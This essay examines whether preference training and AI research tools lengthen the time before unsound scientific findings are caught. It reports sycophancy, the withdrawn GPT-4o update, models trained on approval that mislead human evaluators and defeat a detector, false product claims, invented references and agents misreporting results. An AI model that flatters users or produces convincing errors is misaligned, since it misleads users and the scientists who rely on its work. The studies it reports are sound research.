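In Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, careless methods spread because laboratories earned points when they published, before anyone knew whether a result was true. Similarly, people rate an AI assistant's answers within minutes, and training makes highly rated answers more common. If a scientific claim in an answer is refuted ten years later, the rating can't reflect that. Researchers use these assistants to search the literature, analyse data and draft papers, so a model that has learned to produce convincing errors could make unsound findings take longer to detect. Nobody has yet measured whether this happens.

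### From ratings to a reward

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large collection of text, a stage called pretraining. Developers then fine-tune it on examples of good answers, written by people or by existing models. Preference training comes next:

1. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a person chooses the better one.
2. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices by giving each answer a score.
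3. The developer adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring answers more often, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

This method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain what ideal training would then do. It multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(βr), where β is the strength of the training, and rescales the results so that they add up to one.

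Suppose a user states a mistaken belief, and the model can agree or correct it. If raters prefer agreement 60% of the time, training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5^β, where β measures how strongly training optimizes for approval. A model that originally agreed 20% of the time would agree 27% of the time at β = 1, 65% at β = 5 and 94% at β = 10. Real training is less exact, but it can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong tendency in the model.

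Raters can also approve an error because nobody yet knows it is one. If a doctor in 2007 had asked an assistant about codeine and breastfeeding, an answer based on the *Lancet* report would have agreed with most of the literature and probably earned a good rating. The baby's codeine level was not published until 2020. A developer could train a later model on newer papers, but the old rating would still count as approval unless someone changed it.

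Companies update AI models much faster than journals correct the literature. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) mentions five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. At that rate, a company would release about nine updates in the median 640 days between a retracted paper's publication and its retraction.

### OpenAI's withdrawn update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

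OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It still considers the ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests gave good results, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and the company decided to trust the users. Their approval was a poor check because OpenAI had trained the model partly on user approval.

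By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI could see the problem with GPT‑4o. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight. That might reduce flattery, but it might not reduce scientific errors, because a scientist can be satisfied with a wrong answer for years.

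OpenAI's explanation is its own early assessment, and it can't show how much the thumbs-up ratings contributed to the flattery because the company made several changes at once. OpenAI needed only days to correct the flattery because it is easy to notice, but a false statement in a literature summary can look exactly like a true one.

### Wrong answers that look right

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether preference training makes a model's errors harder to spot. They used two tasks with known answers. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program. Neither group was told whether an output came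 from the model before or after the training.

For the questions, the team trained the model in two ways, using a different reward model for each. One imitated the judgments of people who had evaluated similar answers without a time limit, and the other used preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare models. For programming, the team rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because the students in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests.

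| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements without a time limit | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The outputs were hardly more correct after training. With the first reward, readers' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing. The trained model invented more believable statistics and contradicted itself less often. Its wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed every test a student wrote while failing many tests in the full set. The students spent slightly longer on these programs than on those written before training, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

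Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on whether the output was correct. Those models improved at the tasks, and their wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused most of the problem. The models were small, even for 2024, and the study's readers had only minutes to check an answer, while a peer reviewer normally has hours. But the readers could see the full passage, whereas reviewers seldom see the raw data.

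In a later experiment, *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of delaying ratings until the outcome was known. They trained shopping assistants that could see product details hidden from the customer. One version learned from ratings given straight after the conversation, and another from ratings given after a simulated outcome, such as finding out whether a television had the required resolution. A language model played the customer during training, but 200 people then tried the finished assistants.

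| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Share who regretted their purchase | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings hardly differed, so a developer who relied on them would not have known which assistant gave better advice.

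*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), by the same group, found that when a product's feature was unspecified, the assistant claimed the product had the desired feature 20.9% of the time before preference training and 84.5% afterwards. When the assistant's information showed that the feature was missing, the false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. Its internal probabilities suggested that it still distinguished true claims from false ones after training, but that this distinction affected its answers less. The first result is more worrying for science because researchers often ask about things nobody knows yet. However, the training aimed only at immediate satisfaction in a single task, while a commercial developer would normally combine several rewards.

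Tests on research tasks are scarcer. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) describes a chemistry test that pairs verified laboratory data with a minimally altered version. The user says a teaching assistant thinks something is wrong with the results, but doesn't say what. A good assistant should defend the sound data and find the flaw in the altered data. Such a test can show whether a model gives in to pressure, but not whether preference training made it do so.

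### How much of the problem comes from preference training

Preference training doesn't always favour agreement with users. For each of many questions, Shapira and colleagues used public reward models to score 64 answers that agreed with a user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the team generated several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the others.

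They also suspect that the bias is stronger when the person who asks the question rates the answer, because that person may share the mistake. They have not tested this, but it would matter for research assistants that learn from their users' ratings, since a scientist who believes in a theory would be both asking about it and judging the reply.

Much of the sycophancy may come from training that happens before preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three families of open models on three measures of sycophancy. Before preference training, the fine-tuned models already scored at least 92% as high as they did after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Approval could still have influenced the fine-tuning, since developers choose the examples and may take some from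 models that have already had preference training.

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) distinguish shifting towards an answer suggested in the question from dropping an answer when a user objects. They tested 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions. Even models that had only been pretrained shifted towards suggested answers, and they shifted more when the suggestion came from a professor than from an unreliable source. But they largely kept their answers when a user objected without giving a reason. Every model with further training dropped correct answers more often than the pretrained-only models did. When the user named an alternative, most of the further-trained models abandoned firmly held answers about as often as loosely held ones.

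Yang and colleagues found that pretrained models often abandoned correct answers under pressure, which seems to conflict with the results of Yao and colleagues. But Yang's simulated users went on to offer justifications and citations, while Yao's comparison used a bare objection. Both studies suggest that changing the preference ratings alone won't remove sycophancy. If deference to experts comes from pretraining, an assistant may repeat a prestigious but unsound claim however people rate its answers.

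### Three routes to a longer lag

These experiments cover minutes or single conversations. To connect them with a lag of years requires assumptions about how scientists find errors.

The simplest way AI tools could lengthen the detection lag is by increasing the number of papers without increasing the number of people able to check them. Suppose checkers catch 40% of the remaining unsound papers each year, so the mean lag is 1/0.4, or 2.5 years. If AI tools double the number of papers and the same checking effort is spread across all of them, checkers catch only 20% a year and the mean lag rises to 5 years. If 100 unsound papers a year were published before the doubling, about 250 would be uncaught at any time. With 200 a year and a 5-year lag, that number would eventually reach about 1,000.

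Training on approval could also make unsound work look sounder. In the experiment with untimed judgements, readers rejected 59.0% of wrong answers before the model was trained and 34.9% afterwards. If scientific checkers lost the same proportion of their ability, the yearly chance would fall from 40% to about 24%.

| Change | Caught each year | Mean lag | Still uncaught after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
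| None | 40% | 2.5 years | 8% |
| Twice as many papers | 20% | 5.0 years | 33% |
| Errors harder to notice | 24% | 4.2 years | 26% |
| Both | 12% | 8.5 years | 53% |

The calculation makes four assumptions, none of them quite true: every unsound paper has the same chance of being caught each year, checkers divide a fixed amount of effort evenly, the share of unsound papers doesn't change, and someone eventually catches them all. Checkers concentrate on influential papers, so many more obscure ones might make little difference to the claims people use. Polished writing also can't affect a replication with new data or a check for impossible numbers. And if AI tools doubled both the amount of checking and the number of papers, the mean lag would stay at 2.5 years.

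The third route is repetition. An assistant that supports what its users already believe gives them less reason to check it. According to *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025), search systems can favour information that matches the view in the query. In Greenberg's study of muscle disease, four papers with patient data supported the amyloid claim and six weakened it. If each supportive paper doubled the odds a reader gave the claim and each of the others halved them, someone who began at even odds and read all ten would end at 4 to 1 against it. Someone whose assistant returned only the four supportive papers would end at 16 to 1 in favour.

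*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) also treats sycophancy as a sampling problem, and describes earlier work in which people became more certain of their views after using agreeable models. Sycophancy would mainly lengthen persistence, because users would keep receiving support for claims that others had refuted. It could also lengthen the detection lag if fewer scientists felt the need to test a popular claim.

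Measuring the lag directly will take time. At the end of 2026, papers written with an assistant released in 2025 are less than two years old, so their corrections would look faster than they really are, as with other recent papers.

### Fields where results are hard to judge

Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, made a general version of this argument in his 2019 essay *What Failure Looks Like*. He expected machine learning to become better at goals that people can measure quickly than at goals they can't. It is easier to train a system to persuade people than to help them find out what is true, because a rating immediately shows whether the persuasion worked.

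Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith is most optimistic about the work in this field that people can evaluate with experiments or formal methods, such as mathematical proof. He hopes AI systems could do much of this work and that it would then help people automate conceptual research safely. In a comment on the essay, he argues that human evaluation has a decent record in biology, physics and computer science, or at least a better one than in philosophy and futurism.

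The Aβ*56 case partly supports him, since biologists could look for the protein and several did. But they left most of their failures to find it unpublished, so their experiments led to little public correction. A field can therefore have a long detection lag even when its experiments are quick.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that alignment research includes many tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. AI systems doing this research could therefore produce a convincing but mistaken safety assessment without intending to deceive anyone. This is an argument, not an experimental result.

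Using expert raters and giving them more time should help when an expert can see the error in the work itself. However, Wen and colleagues tested one reward based on judgements made without a time limit, and it increased approval of wrong answers as much as the Chatbot Arena reward did. More time also wouldn't have helped a reviewer discover that Fujii's patients did not exist, because that required asking for the records.

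Developers can also reward outcomes that a program verifies, such as a correct proof or code that passes its tests. The reward then doesn't depend on a rater's taste, but this works only where a reliable check exists. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes a disagreement about what happens when the checker accepts some wrong answers. On one account, a checker that is wrong up to 20% of the time lowers performance by less than one point. The study tests whether the harm depends on how many questions share the same accepted wrong answer, and recommends checking whether the model already tends to give that answer. In research, a reward for any p-value below 0.05 might be especially vulnerable, because selective analysis can produce one from almost any dataset.

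Verified rewards may not fix sycophancy either. Yang and colleagues found that one model family's agreement with users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5% after a final stage of training on verifiable tasks. The rise was much smaller in another family, so this may not be typical. For most scientific claims, the outcome also arrives too late to use as a reward. Developers could train on old claims that researchers have since tested, but even SCORE, with its large budget, produced replications of only 164 papers.

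Another response is to train models to criticise other models' work. A developer can plant an error in a sound paper and reward the critic for finding it, without waiting for a retraction. But real errors may differ from planted ones. Wen and colleagues tested a detector based on a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but when Wen and colleagues tried it on errors from their own preference-trained model, it did little better than chance. They also note that few studies of AI help for human evaluators have tested it on subtle, misleading errors. A fairer test would use papers whose flaws were discovered only years later, as long as the critic's training data didn't mention those flaws.

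## AI-written papers and AI reviewers

Some AI systems now produce whole papers, and others review them, though most scientists who use an AI assistant still write the paper themselves and journals still ask people to review it. If AI both writes and reviews a paper, an unsound finding could be published without anyone having checked it closely, which would leave more errors for later readers to detect.

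### How the AI Scientist produces a paper

The best-known system of this kind is the AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI introduced in 2024. It uses existing language models to do machine-learning research, in which every experiment runs on a computer. The first version modified a program that a person had written. A later version writes its own, as Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, explain:

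1. The system proposes research ideas, searches an online index of papers and discards ideas that are too close to existing work.
2. It writes code for an experiment and runs it. If the code fails, the system tries to repair it. If the code works, a model that can read images checks the graphs.
3. It tries many variations of the experiment, and a language model picks the most promising one as the starting point for the next stage.
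4. It writes the paper from its notes and graphs, and searches the index again for references.
5. An automated reviewer scores the result.

The whole process takes from several hours to more than 15 hours. In the third step, the language model evaluates variations partly by their performance figures and the quality of their graphs. This evaluation is a quick approval signal, although the system uses it to select experiments rather than to train a model.

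The automated reviewer is a language model that reads the finished PDF and follows the reviewing guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. It scores the paper's soundness, presentation and contribution, lists strengths and weaknesses, and recommends acceptance or rejection. It reviews each paper five times, then acts as the senior reviewer who would normally settle disagreements, reading all five reviews and making a final decision.

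### How well the scores match human decisions

Yamada and colleagues compared the automated reviewer's decisions with those of another leading conference, ICLR. For a human baseline, they used a 2021 experiment in which two NeurIPS committees independently reviewed the same papers. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of accepted papers that a reviewer accepts and the share of rejected papers that it rejects. Guessing would score 50%.

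| Reviewer | Balanced accuracy | Rejected papers it would accept | Accepted papers it would reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | 66% | 17% | 52% |
| Automated reviewer, papers from 2017–2024 | 69% | 45% | 17% |
| Automated reviewer, papers from 2025 | 66% | 52% | 17% |

The last row is the fairest test, because those decisions could not have been in the model's training data. There, the automated reviewer's balanced accuracy equals the human committee's, but it makes different mistakes. If a conference received 100 papers and accepted 32, matching ICLR's 2025 acceptance rate of 32%, the rates in the table imply that the automated reviewer would accept about 62 papers, including 35 that the conference rejected. A human committee would accept about 27, including 12 that the conference rejected.

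The comparison is rough because a stricter cut-off would make the automated reviewer less lenient and the human figures come from a different conference. More importantly, agreement with a conference's decision doesn't measure whether a finding is true. Fujii's trials and the Aβ\*56 paper passed peer review, and a program that perfectly imitated their reviewers would have accepted them too.

The same problem affects another of the team's results. The AI Scientist's papers scored higher when it used newer language models, but those scores came from the automated reviewer. The papers may contain better research, or they may only look more like papers that reviewers accept.

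### The workshop paper

With the organisers' permission, the Sakana team also submitted three of the system's papers to human reviewers at an ICLR 2025 workshop that welcomed negative results. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might be AI-generated, but not which ones. One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as planned.

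The accepted paper was about whether neural networks can combine familiar parts in new ways, for instance by solving arithmetic expressions more complicated than those they were trained on. The system added a penalty for large changes in the network's internal representation from one symbol to the next. The penalty didn't help and sometimes made the network perform worse.

Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) report in *The AI Scientist-v2* that they checked the code behind an AI-written paper and found that the networks' training and test data overlapped by about 57%. A network can answer a repeated example from memory, so the test was a poor measure of how it handled new ones. The AI-written paper also misinterpreted one graph, and its text contradicted another.

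Neither of the two reviews the team published mentions the overlap, which the reviewers could hardly have seen without the code. But they could have asked what the penalty applied to, which the text left ambiguous. The team thought readers might assume it was the network's running memory, when it was the representation of each input symbol. One reviewer made this mistake when summarising the paper, but gave it the highest of the three scores and claimed to be fairly confident.

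One acceptance is weak evidence of the system's quality. The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions. If each of the three papers had a 30% chance, at least one would get in about two-thirds of the time. People had also chosen the three ideas from about forty, run the system several times on each and submitted the best manuscript for each idea. The team says it wanted to know whether the system could produce one acceptable paper, not how often. The team considered none of the three good enough for the main conference.

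The experiment showed that software can write a short paper that reviewers will recommend despite a serious flaw in its code. Human authors make such mistakes too, and this flaw became known quickly only because the team checked the code and published what it found.

### An independent test of the first version

*Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (Beel, Kan and Baumgart, 2025) reports a test of the system's first version, run with a language model from May 2024. The researchers asked the system to make movie recommendation software use less energy. It attempted twelve experiments, and five failed because of coding errors. The other seven became papers, four of which contained wrong or invented numbers.

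In one experiment, the system was supposed to test four values of a setting but used the same value every time, and it didn't rerun the standard method for comparison. Its new method then seemed more accurate than the standard one, which was impossible because the new method was designed only to save computation. Another paper claimed an energy saving because training took 115 seconds instead of 116, although the program used more memory.

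The system's own reviewer rejected all seven papers but missed their most serious flaws. It also rejected nine of ten papers by human authors, including at least four of the five that human reviewers had accepted. Ten papers are too few to measure its accuracy, but a reviewer that rejects almost everything will reject bad papers whether or not it detects their flaws. The later version's reviewer, which uses a newer model, accepts too many papers.

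The test used one small dataset and a model that is now old, so the failure rates don't apply to current systems, but the money and time required are still informative. Each paper took about $6 and three and a half hours of human work, mostly by an undergraduate. Beel and colleagues thought someone who skimmed the papers might not be able to tell them from a person's work.

### When the original researchers examine the work

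A more recent study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), gave AI systems much more time to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers by human researchers. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how a model that analyses tables could detect that its new data differ from its training data. For each question, an agent (a system that plans and carries out long tasks) had six days, $3,000 worth of a leading model, Claude Opus 4.8, and rented computers for experiments. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as if for a top conference.

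Both rejected the agents' work, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their first ideas resembled the researchers' own. But the agents tested those ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial data, gave up on the most ambitious ones within about ten hours, and then wrote papers about what didn't work.

In the second paper, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model and found that none detected the change in data. It concluded that no such signal could help, which the paper's reviewer called "a huge leap". The examples in the other paper were chosen without good reason, and one of its measures may have been circular. Both papers were hard to read and full of qualifications.

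A reviewer with only a few hours might miss some of these faults. A reviewer who has not worked on the question may not know that the test data were too easy or that a stronger experiment was possible. A carefully qualified negative result can also seem rigorous, and a reviewer can tell how soon the agent abandoned the alternatives only by reading its logs. NeurIPS tells reviewers to examine a paper's main arguments but doesn't expect them to check every line.

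But in the study, AI reviewers that saw only the finished papers, without the logs, raised many of the same objections as the experts. They listed the most serious objections among many minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient AI reviewer, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to get a better score. Assistant agents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case before the final draft. The agents failed mainly through poor judgement, so asking AI systems to be honest would not prevent papers like these.

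The study covers only two questions. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the problem. A repeat of one experiment with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had mostly the same faults. To rule out bias, other experts would still need to review the papers without knowing who wrote them.

### How papers and reviews could weaken each other

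Authors who know that a program will judge their work can tailor it to that program. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* that this could become self-reinforcing. Papers that take little effort to produce overload reviewers, who then rely more on quick judgements or automated tools. Quick reviews reward papers that look complete, so more authors produce such papers.

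In a mathematical model of this argument, authors choose between work designed to get accepted and exploratory work, which takes more resources and is less certain to please reviewers. Reviewers choose between checking carefully and judging quickly from superficial signs of quality. People and AI systems can make any of these choices.

In the main example, an author gains 1 from an accepted paper and loses 0.2 by doing exploratory work or 0.1 by doing work designed for acceptance. Careful reviewers accept 65% of exploratory papers and 45% of papers designed for acceptance, while quick reviewers accept 45% and 65%, respectively. An author's average gain is the chance of acceptance minus the loss.

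| Type of work | Gain if all reviews are careful | Gain if all reviews are quick |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Designed for acceptance | 0.35 | 0.55 |

If a share *y* of reviews is quick, the advantage of writing for acceptance is

−0.1 + 0.4*y*

This becomes positive once more than a quarter of reviews are quick. Reviewers' advantage from quick judgements depends in a similar way on the share *x* of authors who write for acceptance:

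−0.2 + 0.4*x*

The net gain from quick reviewing becomes positive once more than half of authors write for acceptance. If the share of authors writing for acceptance and the share of reviewers reviewing quickly are both below their thresholds, careful reviewing and exploratory work support each other, and both spread. If both shares are above them, quick reviewing and writing for acceptance spread instead. No one can then improve matters alone, because an author who switches to exploratory work will probably face a quick reviewer.

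In Liu and colleagues' model, conferences accept 65% of papers in either situation, so counting publications wouldn't be enough to detect the change. If a paper designed for acceptance has 60% of the scientific value of an exploratory one, the total value falls by 40%. But Liu and colleagues chose the 60% figure, and the total value rose when they set it to 120%, so the loss comes from their assumption.

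Making papers easier to produce can cause the problem even if every review is careful. Suppose AI tools let an author who writes for acceptance submit two papers for every exploratory one. Together, the two papers bring an average gain of 0.70, compared with 0.45 for the exploratory paper.

Once quick reviewing is established, it is hard to reverse. In the example, conferences would have to guarantee careful reviews for more than 75% of papers, or pay reviewers enough to outweigh the time they save by reviewing quickly. A temporary payment also works if it lasts until careful reviewing would continue without it. The model leaves out replication and criticism after publication, so an author keeps the full reward for a paper that others later refute. In practice, the risk of refutation might discourage some careless work, although refutation usually comes too late to affect an author's next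 job.

There is evidence for parts of the argument, but nobody has measured the whole loop. Liu and colleagues invented the numbers in their example and did not estimate how strongly real authors and reviewers respond to one another, though they cite several relevant studies. In one audit of AI research systems, detection of hidden problems, such as test data leaking into training, was 53.7% accurate from the paper alone and 81.5% accurate with the code and other records. In tests, language-model reviewers have often recommended accepting fabricated papers. In a study of 139 Austrian grant proposals, people tended to select those they considered more novel, but the language model GPT-4o did not.

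Reviewers have a reason to save time. ICLR 2026 received 19,525 valid submissions and 76,139 reviews, nearly four for each paper. Researchers have found signs of language models in the text of conference reviews since at least 2024. Some of those reviews may still have been careful, because a reviewer can read a paper closely and then use a chatbot to improve the wording.

### Invented references

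A reference to a study that doesn't exist is one sign that authors and reviewers haven't checked a paper. Maxim Topaz, who researches AI in health care at Columbia University, began counting such references after a chatbot added one to a commentary it was polishing for him. He told 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that he had checked the references himself, but a journal editor caught the fake one.

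In May 2026, Topaz's team published an audit in *The Lancet* that covered about 2.5 million biomedical papers. That October, the team published another in *PNAS* that covered 500,000 science and engineering papers. The biomedical figures come from Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), and the science and engineering figures come from a Columbia press release published by Business News This Week (2026).

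| Year of publication | Biomedical papers with an invented reference | Science and engineering papers with an invented reference |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 | 1 in 1,600 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 | 1 in 650 |
| Early 2026 | 1 in 277 | 1 in 435 |

In the *PNAS* audit, a program checked 21.6 million references and flagged 1,135, in 619 papers, because it could not find the cited titles. Two experts examined a random 400 of these and confirmed that 85.8% were invented. The true numbers are therefore somewhat lower than reported, unless the program missed many invented references. It may have, because it checked only references with a digital identifier. The *Lancet* audit had a similar restriction and did not estimate how many invented references it missed, according to *Practical Neurology*.

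Most of the affected papers have only one or two invented references, which may be unimportant to their conclusions, but some have many more. In one 2025 paper about a surgical technique, 18 of the 30 references the team checked were invented. In the *PNAS* audit, more than a third of the invented references came from 27 papers that had at least five each. Invented references were also about 57% more common in biomedical review articles than in other papers. That matters because other authors rely on reviews, as they did when the omega-3 claim spread.

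Journals had retracted two of the 619 papers by the time of the *PNAS* audit, and 98.4% of the biomedical papers had no correction or retraction. This mainly shows that nobody had looked, although anyone could have searched for the missing title on the day the paper appeared. It isn't good evidence that journals respond slowly, because many of them probably had not heard of the problem before the audits.

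AI probably contributed to the rise. Language models became popular in 2023, and the biomedical rate began to climb steeply in mid-2024. In a preprint that has not yet been peer-reviewed, Topaz's team reports that 26 language models invented 55% of the medical references they were asked to supply. But the audits did not establish how any particular reference came about, and paper mills and deliberate misconduct are other possible causes. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* describes 11 papers in one surgical journal that shared two core authors and contained 15 invented references.

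A model that has only learned to predict text can combine a real scientist's name with a plausible title, so even if language models wrote most of the invented references, that would not show that training on human approval was the cause. Researchers could test whether this training makes the problem worse by asking the same model for references before and after it and counting how many are real.

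## AI tools that look for errors in published work

Language models can invent references, but they can also read a paper in minutes and list its mistakes. Few scientists have time to recheck published papers, so automated checking is the main reason to expect AI to shorten the time it takes to detect errors. Tests from 2025 and 2026 partly support this. The tools find many real mistakes, but most are minor, and someone still has to decide which ones matter.

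### A search of 2,500 papers

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to check 2,500 papers from the ICLR and NeurIPS conferences and the machine-learning journal TMLR. The model looked for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, miscalculated tables and text that contradicted a figure. A second pass discarded likely false alarms and marked mistakes that might change a result or mislead a reader. The process cost less than $0.50 per paper.

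The program flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper and at least one in 99.2% of papers. *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026) has the second figure in its headline. That figure is a poor guide to how many papers are unsound, because a wrong cross-reference counts as a mistake.

Members of the team examined all 316 flags in 60 of the papers and confirmed 263 (83.2%), so about one flag in six was a false alarm. One false alarm arose because the text-recognition software had dropped a square root sign from a formula. The team considered 86 of the confirmed mistakes substantive, and the program had marked 62 of those as substantive. The checkers were judging their own tool, which may have made them generous. They had also picked papers with at least one potentially serious flag, so the false-alarm rate may be different in other papers.

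To estimate how many errors the program missed, the team planted 90 in copies of five of their own papers. The program found 60% of them.

Other models are much less selective. Thelwall asked the three models from his retraction test whether articles in eight journals contained "clear errors". All three flagged most of the articles, and Gemma 3 flagged almost all of them, so an editor could not use the answers to decide what to retract.

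### What the tools miss

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning papers and tested twelve systems, including their own, Skepthical. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) used real errors from 26 mathematics and computer-science papers that their authors later corrected or retracted. Google's tool splits a paper into parts, uses more computation on the difficult ones and combines the results.

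| Test | Errors | Share found by the best system | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zubeldia and colleagues, astrophysics | 177 planted | 71% | Under 10% of flags for most systems |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, machine learning | 180 planted | 81% | Under 10% of flags for most systems |
| Litvak, psychology | 100 planted | 71% | Not measured |
| Jayaram and colleagues, mathematics and computer science | 29 real | 90% | Not reported |

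Detection rates depend heavily on the model. Given the same one-sentence request, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the astrophysics errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. Two small models fine-tuned on review data found less than 3% in either field. Their size may be the reason, but a model can clearly learn to write like a reviewer without learning to find mistakes.

Giving a tool the cited papers can help it catch misquotations, the kind of error that spread the claim about opioid addiction. Skepthical, which has to retrieve and read those papers, found 46.7% of the false citations in astrophysics, while no other system found more than 26.7%. It had no such advantage in machine learning, perhaps because the models had already been trained on that literature.

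In Litvak's test, the systems together found 93 of the 100 errors. The other seven were all omissions, where he had deleted information from the paper. This is a serious gap, because the *Lancet* codeine report misled readers by leaving out the baby's codeine level.

Geekweek Interia's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?* describes a preprint in which the best AI model found 96% of the flaws planted in medical trials and human reviewers found 27%. The gap probably exaggerates the model's advantage, since reviewers don't usually read a paper only to hunt for flaws.

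### Numbers, images and suspicious wording

Some narrower programs need no language model. One kind, of which statcheck is the best known, recalculates p-values from the other numbers in a paper. If authors report a t-statistic of 1.90 with 28 degrees of freedom and "p < 0.05", the program flags the result because the correct p-value is about 0.07. Another kind looks for impossible averages. When 25 patients each report a whole number of headaches, the average must be a multiple of 0.04, so an average of 3.47 is impossible. An editor can confirm either problem with a calculator, but neither check would catch fabricated numbers that are consistent with each other.

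Image-checking software searches figures for repeated regions, as analysts did by eye with the Aβ*56 blots, and can compare a figure with thousands of others. Paper-mill detectors look for features that mass-produced manuscripts share, including odd phrases left when software rewords copied text.

These detectors can flag more studies than people can readily check. Lacsina reported in *AI flags 250,000 cancer studies as scientists warn of fake research surge* (July 2026) that a screening tool had found signs linked to paper mills in 250,000 studies. At one hour per study, checking them would take about 140 people working full-time for a year. A resemblance to paper-mill work also doesn't prove that a study is false.

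### Rerunning code and data

AI agents can also repeat an analysis. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 the papers and data for 180 studies from SCORE, the replication programme described earlier. The model wrote and ran its own code five times for each study. It produced no usable estimate for 11 studies. For the rest, it reached the original conclusion in 80% of cases but came within 0.05 standard deviations of the original effect in only 24%. Some mismatches arose because the original data were unavailable and the model had to use data from a later replication.

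Human analysts had reanalysed 82 of the same studies. The model's conclusions matched the original ones in 95% of these and the analysts' conclusions did in 83%, but this doesn't mean the model was more accurate. The analysts were free to choose their own methods, while the model was instructed to test the paper's claim. The model's effect sizes were moderately correlated with the published ones (0.46) and hardly at all with the analysts' (0.11). A checker that stays close to the paper may repeat its questionable choices.

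*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a separate comparison in which an agent and a human audit agreed on 86% of 340 statistical claims. A third check of the disagreements found mistakes on both sides.

Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* reports that SAI Labs used agents to rerun experiments from papers selected for talks at ICML 2026, another leading AI conference. The agents reproduced more than 40% of the claims in only 34 of the 92 papers that had at least five testable claims, 程 reports. Many failures had innocent causes, such as missing files or outdated software, and four papers relied on AI models that are no longer online. Others were more troubling, including a paper that claimed its method trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters when the released version had trained 6.31%.

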